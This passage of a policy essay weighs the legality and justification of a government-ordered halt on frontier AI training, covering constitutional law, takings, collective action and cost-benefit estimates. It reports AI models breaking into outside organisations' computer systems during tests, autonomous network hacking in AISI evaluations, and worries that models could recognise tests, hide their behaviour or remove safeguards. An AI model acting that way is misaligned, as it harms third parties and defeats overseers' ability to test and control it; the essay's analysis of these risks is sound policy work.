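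### Who may write the standard

Letting developers write the standard is the riskiest part of the design. The National Industrial Recovery Act of 1933 let trade associations draft "codes of fair competition" for their industries. Once the president approved a code, it bound every firm in the industry, including those that had opposed it, and the antitrust laws did not apply to it. If an industry had no code, the president could impose one. The act therefore had both a private agreement and a fallback rule. The Supreme Court unanimously struck it down in *A.L.A. Schechter Poultry Corp. v. United States* (1935), partly because Congress had given the president almost no guidance on what a code should contain.

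The Supreme Court has not struck down a federal statute for giving an agency too much discretion since 1935. It requires only that Congress supply an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency, and it has accepted very broad ones. In 2001 it upheld a law telling the Environmental Protection Agency to set the air quality standards needed to protect public health, though it added that Congress must give substantial guidance on rules that affect the whole economy. A statute telling the Commerce Department to approve any standard "in the public interest" might survive, but listing the harms to prevent, as the July FRONTIER Act does, would be much safer, especially since several justices want a stricter test.

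Courts worry more about delegation to private companies. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the largest coal producers, together with a majority of the miners, set working hours for everyone else. It objected that the rule-makers had interests opposed to those of the people who had to obey the rules. Meta could raise the same objection to a standard written by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

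A law can let companies propose safety standards if officials make the final decision. In June 2025, in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, the Supreme Court upheld a telephone subsidy programme in which a private company works out how much carriers must pay, because the Federal Communications Commission makes the final decision. The agency needs real control, which means more than a veto. In 2022 an appeals court struck down a law that let a private body write safety rules for horse racing, partly because the Federal Trade Commission could not change those rules. Congress gave the commission the power to change them weeks later. For this reason, the model statute lets the Commerce Department amend a standard as well as reject it.

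A remaining objection is that private companies would decide whether the halt happened, but Congress can make a rule depend on a future event, including a private choice. In *Currin v. Wallace* (1939), the Supreme Court upheld compulsory tobacco inspections that began in a market only if two-thirds of the growers who voted wanted them. The growers decided only whether a rule written by Congress would apply, and companies would have the same role under a law that stopped training.

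But the statute should not require all developers to agree. If it did, a company that was behind could stop its rivals by refusing every proposal. In 1928 the Supreme Court struck down a Seattle rule that let neighbours block a home for poor elderly people by withholding consent, because they could withhold it for selfish reasons. Under the model statute, one developer can propose a standard without the others, and the department can approve it over their objections. The standard is "common" in that all the companies it covers must follow it, even if they did not agree to it. Approval without unanimity makes the deadline hard to exploit, though some would see it as a poor substitute for agreement.

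### What due process requires

The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take anyone's liberty or property without due process of law, but people affected by a general rule made by Congress have no right to individual hearings. The Supreme Court explained why in *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization* (1915), a case about an increase in the valuation of all taxable property in Denver. It reasoned that a rule for thousands of people would be unworkable if each had to be heard, and that they are protected by their power over those who make the rule.

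Only a handful of companies train models above 10²⁶ operations, and they could argue that a rule for so few is a set of individual orders. The government's best answer is that the limit applies to all of them for the same reason and would apply to any newcomer. That answer would fail if Congress named the companies or set the threshold so that only one of them exceeded it. The Constitution also forbids bills of attainder, which are laws that punish particular people without a trial. If Congress passed a statute that named OpenAI after months of speeches about its misconduct, the company could bring that claim as well.

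Officials must hold an individual hearing when they judge a particular company's training run, as they would under the model statute's exemption, but they can sometimes act first and hold the hearing later. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining and Reclamation Association* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let inspectors immediately close a mine that put the public in imminent danger. The owner could then ask for temporary relief, and officials had to answer within five days. An emergency order against a training run could follow the same pattern. The July FRONTIER Act promises an "expedited" hearing, which is weaker than a fixed deadline because a provisional order lasting 45 days could expire before a slow official reached a decision.

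People must also be able to tell what the law forbids, especially if they could go to prison for breaking it. A limit on the number of operations used in training meets this requirement because engineers can calculate that number before they start. A ban on "superintelligence" does not, unless Congress defines the term by something developers can measure in advance.

### Whether the government would have to pay

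Developers could also claim just compensation under the Fifth Amendment, because a regulation can count as a taking even if the owner keeps the property. The owners of the gold mines closed in 1942 received no compensation, but developers could argue that a halt reduced the value of their property so much that it amounted to a taking.

*Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002) is the closest precedent on a temporary halt. Building on the slopes around Lake Tahoe was washing nutrients into the water, which fed algae and made the lake less clear. In 1981 the regional planning agency stopped most building on sensitive land for 32 months while it wrote a plan. The Supreme Court later held in *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992) that the government must normally pay an owner whose land loses all its value. The Tahoe landowners sued, arguing that their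 land had been worthless for 32 months and that the government should pay for that period.

The landowners lost six to three. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that a court must consider the property as a whole, including its future use, and that land recovers its value when a temporary ban ends. If every delay required payment, officials would have to plan in a hurry or not at all. A moratorium could still be a taking, and to decide whether it is, a court has to weigh the economic loss, the owner's reasonable expectations when investing, and the nature of the government's action. Stevens added that a moratorium of more than a year might deserve "special skepticism", although the trial judge had found 32 months reasonable in this case.

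A developer would point out that chips, unlike land, lose value over time. If a chip loses a third of its value each year (an invented rate), it is worth about 67% of its original price after 12 months and 34% after 32 months. By then, a half-trained model may be worthless because rivals abroad have released better ones. A court therefore has good reason to be less patient with a halt on AI than with one on building.

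The loss is not total, however, because the model statute lets the developer use its chips to serve customers, train smaller models or do safety research, or rent them out. If 40% of a data centre's value depends on runs above the limit, and that capacity is worth half as much in its next best use, the loss is 20% of the data centre's value (0.4 × 0.5). Courts have refused compensation for much larger losses. In 1915 the Supreme Court upheld a Los Angeles ban on brickmaking that, by the owner's account, cut the value of his land from $800,000 to $60,000. In *Lucas*, the Court also warned that owners of business equipment should expect new rules that might make the equipment worthless.

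The Tahoe agency could lift its moratorium by finishing its plan. If the AI halt could end only when rival companies agreed, a developer that had accepted every reasonable proposal might stay idle because a rival refused to compromise. Requiring the department to write a standard after the deadline is meant to prevent this. The 12-month limit keeps the halt within the period that Stevens treated as less suspicious, and setting the deadline well in advance makes it harder for a company to claim that it invested without warning.

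The content of the standard could give developers a separate legal claim. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property, and that the government could owe compensation if it disclosed data it had promised to keep confidential. A standard that let evaluators inspect a developer's training methods would be fairly safe from such a claim, but one that made the developer share them with competitors would be much easier to challenge.

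Even a developer that won a compensation claim would probably not get the halt lifted. If a federal law serves a public purpose and the property owner can sue for payment, courts normally let the law stand and award money. Congress could reduce the number of claims by letting developers finish training runs they started before the statute passed, or by paying part of the cost of abandoning them. The first option would be cheaper, but it would give developers a reason to start their largest runs while Congress was still debating the bill.

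## Whether a failure to agree justifies coercion

Congress could probably pass a law that stops large training runs if developers miss a deadline for agreeing on a common safety standard. It would still have to justify that law to the people it restrained. Supporters of a halt can argue as follows:

1. Frontier development endangers people who have not consented to the danger.
2. No developer can safely stop alone.
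3. Voluntary agreement has failed.
4. A halt would reduce the danger.
5. No milder measure would reduce it about as much.
6. The government may therefore order a halt.

The developers' failure to agree matters less here than the public debate suggests, because the reason for coercion would be the danger to people outside the companies. If frontier development endangered no outsiders, the failure to agree would give the state no reason to intervene. If it does endanger them, the state may act even if every developer has agreed on a standard, for example because the standard is too weak. Self-regulation is one of the mildest remedies, so when it fails, the government has one less reason to hold back.

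### Whether outsiders are in danger

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that the state may coerce an adult only to prevent harm to others. He treated a "definite risk of damage" as grounds for coercion, as well as actual damage, so a government need not wait for a disaster. He did not treat losses from fair competition as grounds, so a company cannot demand a halt because a rival has a better model. He also warned that officials can abuse a power to prevent harm more easily than a power to punish it, because almost any freedom might help someone do wrong.

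Some of the harm to outsiders has already happened. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' computer systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the open internet. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four cases. A wider search of about 481 million found no others as serious. Whether the cause was a badly aligned model or a badly configured test, the owners of those systems had not agreed to take part. The cause does affect the remedy, because a configuration mistake is a reason to improve test environments before considering a halt.

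Models are also becoming much better at such attacks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network, Zero Energy, and, unlike in earlier tests, planted no weak route for a model to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke in without human help in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12, at a median cost of about $168, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

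The test had no security team defending against the models, and a setup error gave them more access at the start than AISI had intended. AISI also switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies for customers. The results are therefore weak evidence of what a customer could do with the public version. They are more relevant to a stolen model, or to one a developer's staff use without safeguards.

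The evidence for a catastrophe is weaker. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed for METR Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm as of July. Their best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. They relied entirely on the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing.

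In November, with much fuller access, METR reviewed a different danger, that AI might speed up AI research beyond anyone's control. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The blog commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that Anthropic had raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low" in August.

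If the risk is low mainly because models are not capable enough, there is less reason for reassurance as they become more capable. Developers can reply that alignment may improve too, and OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra respects security boundaries better than GPT-5.6 Sol did. But Cotra warns in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that nobody has a settled way to measure whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that training may just teach models to do well on alignment tests.

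Premise 1 is therefore true of computer intrusion but unproven for catastrophe. Supporters of a halt often appeal here to the precautionary principle. Governments adopted a mild version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, agreeing that a lack of full scientific certainty was no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Stronger versions forbid any activity that might cause serious harm until someone proves it safe.

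The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong version of the precautionary principle forbids every option, including the precaution itself. A halt on AI might delay a cure or deny defenders a tool for finding software flaws, and nobody can prove that it would not. The principle seems to give clear advice only when people ignore some of the dangers. Sunstein defended a narrower rule for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate: a government may guard against the worst case if it also considers the precaution's costs and the new dangers it creates. That rule fits frontier AI quite well. It lets a government act on incomplete evidence, but it does not establish that a halt is the right action.

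### Why developers do not stop alone

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained why people who all want the same thing often fail to get it. Each can enjoy the result without contributing, so too few contribute unless the group is small or someone compels or rewards them. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, but that may not be enough for them to manage without the state, because they are rivals in a market, which Olson treated as a special case. If all firms but one limit their output, the remaining firm can take the customers that the others give up. The group therefore needs almost everyone to join, and the last firm to join can demand a lot in return.

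In *Principles of Political Economy* (1848), Mill imagined factory workers who would all be better off with a nine-hour day, although each could earn more by working ten hours while the others worked nine. He argued that a law binding them all would carry out their wishes. A government can justify a halt in the same way if developers want a joint pause but cannot trust each other to keep one.

The premise as stated is too strong, however, because a developer can slow down alone for a while. Cotra reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic slowed some of their reinforcement learning to improve safety after the recent incidents. It is less certain that a developer will keep doing so. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a complaint by the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin that Anthropic dropped its commitments to slow or stop by itself if it could not show that risks were under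 control. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility, and argued that a company can raise the whole industry's standards far more effectively from the frontier. That may be true, but a developer can use the same argument to justify almost any pace of development.

It is still true that one developer's stopping does not stop the others, and the argument needs only this weaker claim. But the claim gives no developer an excuse. A company whose own training run may break into hospitals' computer systems has to stop that run whatever its rivals do, just as a factory may not poison a river even if other factories do.

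### Whether agreement has failed

The developers have cooperated more than premise 3 suggests. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes an outside assessment of the risks from AI agents inside AI developers, in which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta took part. In September Chris Lehane of OpenAI wrote that the company would support international approaches to deciding "when and how development should slow or stop", according to ABC News. By early December the chief executives had been discussing a slowdown in public for less than three months, whereas the EU's code of practice took about ten months to draft. It is therefore more accurate to say that the developers have not yet agreed than that they have failed to agree. A government that wants to know whether they have failed should set a deadline.

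A deadline backed by an official rule may also make agreement more likely. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf described negotiations in the "shadow of hierarchy", meaning that the state can impose a solution if the parties do not find one. A party that likes things as they are would otherwise lose nothing by refusing, but under this threat refusal brings a rule written by officials, which the party may like less than the deal on offer.

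The threat has to be credible. Take a company that values continued racing at 3, a joint pause at 1 and an official halt at 0 (the values are invented). Let q be the chance that the government really imposes the halt. If the company refuses to agree, it can expect 3(1 − q), so it will accept the joint pause only if

3(1 − q) < 1,

which means that q must exceed two-thirds. A bill that nobody expects to pass will not move such a company.

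Adrienne Héritier and Sandra Eckert tested Scharpf's idea in a 2008 article on the European plastics and paper industries. In 2000, while the European Commission was considering new rules on PVC, manufacturers promised to phase out some toxic additives and to recycle 200,000 tonnes of used PVC a year by 2010. They later reported beating the recycling target. Paper companies also promised in 2000 to raise the share of paper recycled in Europe to 56% by 2005. Héritier and Eckert found that the threat of legislation was an important reason for industries to regulate themselves.

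In 1998, European carmakers promised to cut the average carbon dioxide emissions of new cars to 140 grams per kilometre by 2008. The average that year was about 154 grams, and in 2009 the EU replaced the promise with binding limits, which worked. Europe could tolerate a decade of somewhat dirtier cars, but a government could not give AI developers the same latitude if one failure might be irreversible. Officials could also measure emissions, whereas developers have no comparable unit for the danger of losing control of a model.

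David Sacks' charge of regulatory capture applies equally to an agreement made under such a threat. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because it keeps out competitors. A halt on new training would cost the leading developers a great deal, but the company with the best model could keep selling it while nobody was allowed to train a better one. Sacks dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down first, and they have slowed somewhat. But Calvin also lists Anthropic's deals for $500 billion of computing power, which one would not expect from a company preparing to stop.

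Officials can reduce the risk of capture by writing the standard themselves, giving newcomers the same route to approval, and ending the halt on a fixed date.

### What each reason for disagreement permits

Developers may fail to agree for five different reasons, and only some of them help the case for a halt.

If every developer but one accepts a sound standard, the government may impose it on the holdout. Labour ministries in Germany and France do something similar when they extend a wage agreement to employers who did not sign it. Officials must first check that the standard protects the public and not just the companies that wrote it. They may then stop any of the holdout's training runs that break the standard. Halting all developers would punish the companies that had agreed.

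To settle a disagreement about the size of the danger, developers may need facts that some of them are keeping secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible readings. A government may compel developers to hand over such evidence and submit to tests, and it may stop a particular run for a few weeks during the tests if the run itself could do irreversible harm, but it may not treat the lack of agreement as proof of the danger.

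OpenAI and Anthropic both want to measure capability but disagree about how far to rely on perplexity. A halt would be pointless here, because the government can legitimately choose the measure itself, and almost any sensible measure is better than none. The choice is not neutral, since a limit on perplexity favours companies that are good at reinforcement learning. Officials should therefore combine several measures, publish their reasons and set a review date.

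If developers fail to agree on a safety standard because they fear antitrust law, the government should remove that legal obstacle and give them time to reach an agreement. Until it has done so, it cannot fairly hold their failure against them.

Fear of foreign rivals is a legitimate reason for the government to negotiate with other countries, protect model weights from theft and restrict chip exports. A foreign company's recklessness does not entitle an American company to endanger its neighbours. But a halt would impose burdens without any benefit if foreign developers cancelled out everything it achieved.

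### What a halt would achieve if rivals continued

Estimates of the foreign threat depend on the measure. AISI found that open-weight models were four months behind the frontier in cybersecurity, down from six to ten months for most of 2025, according to The Decoder. But AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3, which the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released in July, on an older simulated network that requires 32 steps to take over. CAISI (2026) reported that the model reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American models reached 28.5.

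If the gap is four months, a year-long American halt would give others time to catch up and perhaps move ahead. They would be slower if they depend on copying American models, because those models would stop improving.

China could probably halt its own developers. Since 2023 it has required a security assessment before a company offers most kinds of chatbot to the public. In 2021 it also banned bitcoin mining, which, like AI training, uses large halls of specialised computers. Researchers at Cambridge University estimated that China's share of the world's mining fell from 46% in April 2021 to zero in July, then rebounded to about 22% in September as miners resumed in secret. A frontier training run would be harder to scatter and hide than bitcoin mining, but given that rebound, other countries would want to inspect Chinese data centres and not just accept a promise.

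Whether China would halt them is less clear. In November 2024 Xi Jinping and President Biden agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. In September 2025 a national safety framework from Chinese standards officials listed loss of human control among the risks of AI. But a month earlier, China's cabinet had set ambitious targets for spreading AI through the economy. The agreement and the framework suggest that China takes some of the danger seriously, but neither is an offer to stop training. An American halt that continued only if China joined would give China more reason to respond than an unconditional one.

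An invented example shows how much depends on foreign developers. Suppose the United States is considering a 12-month halt on large training runs. Let p be the chance that frontier development will cause a catastrophe, and H the harm that the catastrophe would do. Let r be the share of the danger that the halt would remove if developers everywhere stopped, f the share of that benefit lost because foreign developers continue, and C the cost of the halt. The halt is worth its cost if

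p × r × (1 − f) × H > C.

If p is 1% and H is $100 trillion (somewhat less than the world produces in a year), the expected harm (p × H) is $1 trillion. The table shows the net benefit of the halt in billions of dollars when C is $120 billion.

| Danger removed if everyone stopped (r) | None of the benefit lost abroad (f = 0) | Half lost (f = 0.5) | Nine-tenths lost (f = 0.9) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
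| 5% | −70 | −95 | −115 |
| 20% | +80 | −20 | −100 |
| 50% | +380 | +130 | −70 |

With r at 20%, the halt is worthwhile if all countries stop, but a mistake if development abroad cancels half of the benefit. If the halt increases the danger by giving the lead to a less careful developer, f is greater than 1 and the halt does harm even if it has no other drawbacks.

The chance of catastrophe, p, matters just as much. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, personally estimated a more than 10% chance that AI could kill everyone (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*). If p is 10% and the other figures stay the same, eight of the nine cases favour the halt. Extinction would also be far worse than losing a year's output. But a government that treated H as unlimited would repeat Judge Warren's mistake over the hydrogen bomb article,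 because any measure with the slightest chance of helping would then count as justified.

The cost, C, is mostly delay. During a halt on training, people could keep using existing models but would wait longer for better ones. Amodei expects AI to produce many more new drugs and to make them more effective. A patient who dies a year before a treatment arrives has not consented to the delay either, so the argument from consent counts against a halt as well as for one. The equation also leaves out who gains and who loses. A developer's profits do not compensate a stranger harmed by its model, which is one reason to demand more safety than the totals alone would suggest.

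### Whether a milder measure would do

A halt that passes this test can still be worse than a cheaper alternative. Suppose that compulsory outside testing would remove 15% of the danger and cost $10 billion, with no foreign losses. Its net benefit would be $140 billion, compared with $80 billion for a halt that removes 20%. The halt would cost an extra $110 billion to remove another five percentage points of the danger, which is worth $50 billion.

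Some milder measures have begun. Anthropic announced in October that it had started giving a METR team the same kind of access as employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that SecureBio and Accenture are also evaluators and that the company is in early talks with Hugging Face, a victim of the July breach. These evaluators can publish their findings, but they cannot stop a training run. Cotra also thinks companies are talking about audits too early, because an auditor needs a clear claim to check and the companies do not yet make structured claims about risk.

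A government could strengthen these arrangements by making them compulsory and letting an official stop a run that failed a test. It could also require a separate check that a test environment has no internet connection. All four of the Claude incidents happened in tests built by the same outside partner, and such a check would probably have prevented them. For released models, OpenAI allows only approved security users to use the version that refuses fewer hacking requests.

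The case for waiting has a weakness, because a technology's effects are often hard to manage by the time they are clear. Amodei calls this the Collingridge dilemma, after the scholar David Collingridge. Milder measures also work only while people remain in control. Inspectors cannot rely on their tests if a model can recognise a test and hide how it would otherwise behave, and no safeguard helps if the model can remove it.

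On the public evidence of late 2026, premise 5 does not hold for the industry as a whole, because compulsory testing, safer test environments and a power to stop a particular run would deal with most of the danger demonstrated so far. The premise could become true soon, perhaps within a model generation or two, so a legislature has good reason to define in advance which test results would trigger a wider halt.

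### Who may give the order

Even if all five premises were true, they would show only that a halt was a good idea, not that a particular official may impose it. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the philosopher Joseph Raz proposed that an authority is legitimate over people if they would better follow the reasons they already have by obeying it than by deciding for themselves. By this test, a harbour pilot has legitimate authority over a captain who does not know the channel.

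A government easily passes this test with developers who want a joint pause, because obeying an order gets them the pause they could not achieve by acting separately. Meta is a harder case. If it sincerely thinks the danger is small, an order helps it act on good reasons only if officials understand the danger better than it does. They might, because they can compel evidence from every developer and use classified tests, while each company sees only its own models. But if officials keep that evidence secret, everyone else has to take their expertise on trust.

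Democratic theories offer another answer to Meta. Jeremy Waldron argued in *Law and Disagreement* (1999) that people need common rules because they disagree, and that a law deserves respect if it comes from a procedure that gave everyone an equal say. A company that loses a vote in Congress has had a chance to persuade the people who made the rule, and it can try again after the next election. It has no such chance if its rivals make the rule or a cabinet secretary imposes it by letter. Waldron's argument therefore supports a statute much more than an executive order. The argument is weaker for people abroad, who have no vote but may face the danger or lose a model they use.

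R Street, a free-market think tank, called the June order against Anthropic a standing tool that officials could use against "any lab, model, or company that becomes inconvenient". Supporters of a halt have to take this objection seriously, because a president who can stop any training run has power over companies that millions of people depend on. A threshold that applies to all developers, written findings and a fast appeal would limit abuse. A halt should also bind the government's own laboratories and contractors. If the armed forces could keep training models while everyone else had to stop, the halt would concentrate the most dangerous technology in the government's hands.

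Polls suggest that many Americans would accept slower AI development. In spring 2025, Gallup asked people to choose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI capabilities develop more slowly, and developing those capabilities as quickly as possible, even if that means fewer rules. Eighty percent chose the rules and 9% chose speed. In April 2025, the Pew Research Center reported that 58% worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, and 21% that it would go too far. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, reported that 64% wanted superhuman AI either never developed or not developed until it is proven safe and controllable.

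The wording of the questions limits what these answers can show. Gallup asked about rules, and a person can want rules without wanting a halt. The Future of Life Institute's 64% includes both people who would allow superhuman AI under some conditions and people who would never allow it. None of the three questions described a halt on training, how long it would last, what it would cost or whether China would join. All three surveys predate the July breach, which may have changed opinions.

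Even a poll with a better question would not authorise a halt. People answering a survey do not have to hear the other side, weigh a halt against other uses of public money or take responsibility for the result. Their answers also contain no definition of a frontier model, time limit or right of appeal, so there would be no rule for developers to obey or judges to enforce. Members of Congress can learn from a poll that voting for a halt might be popular, but they still have to pass the law, and voters can remove them if it turns out badly.
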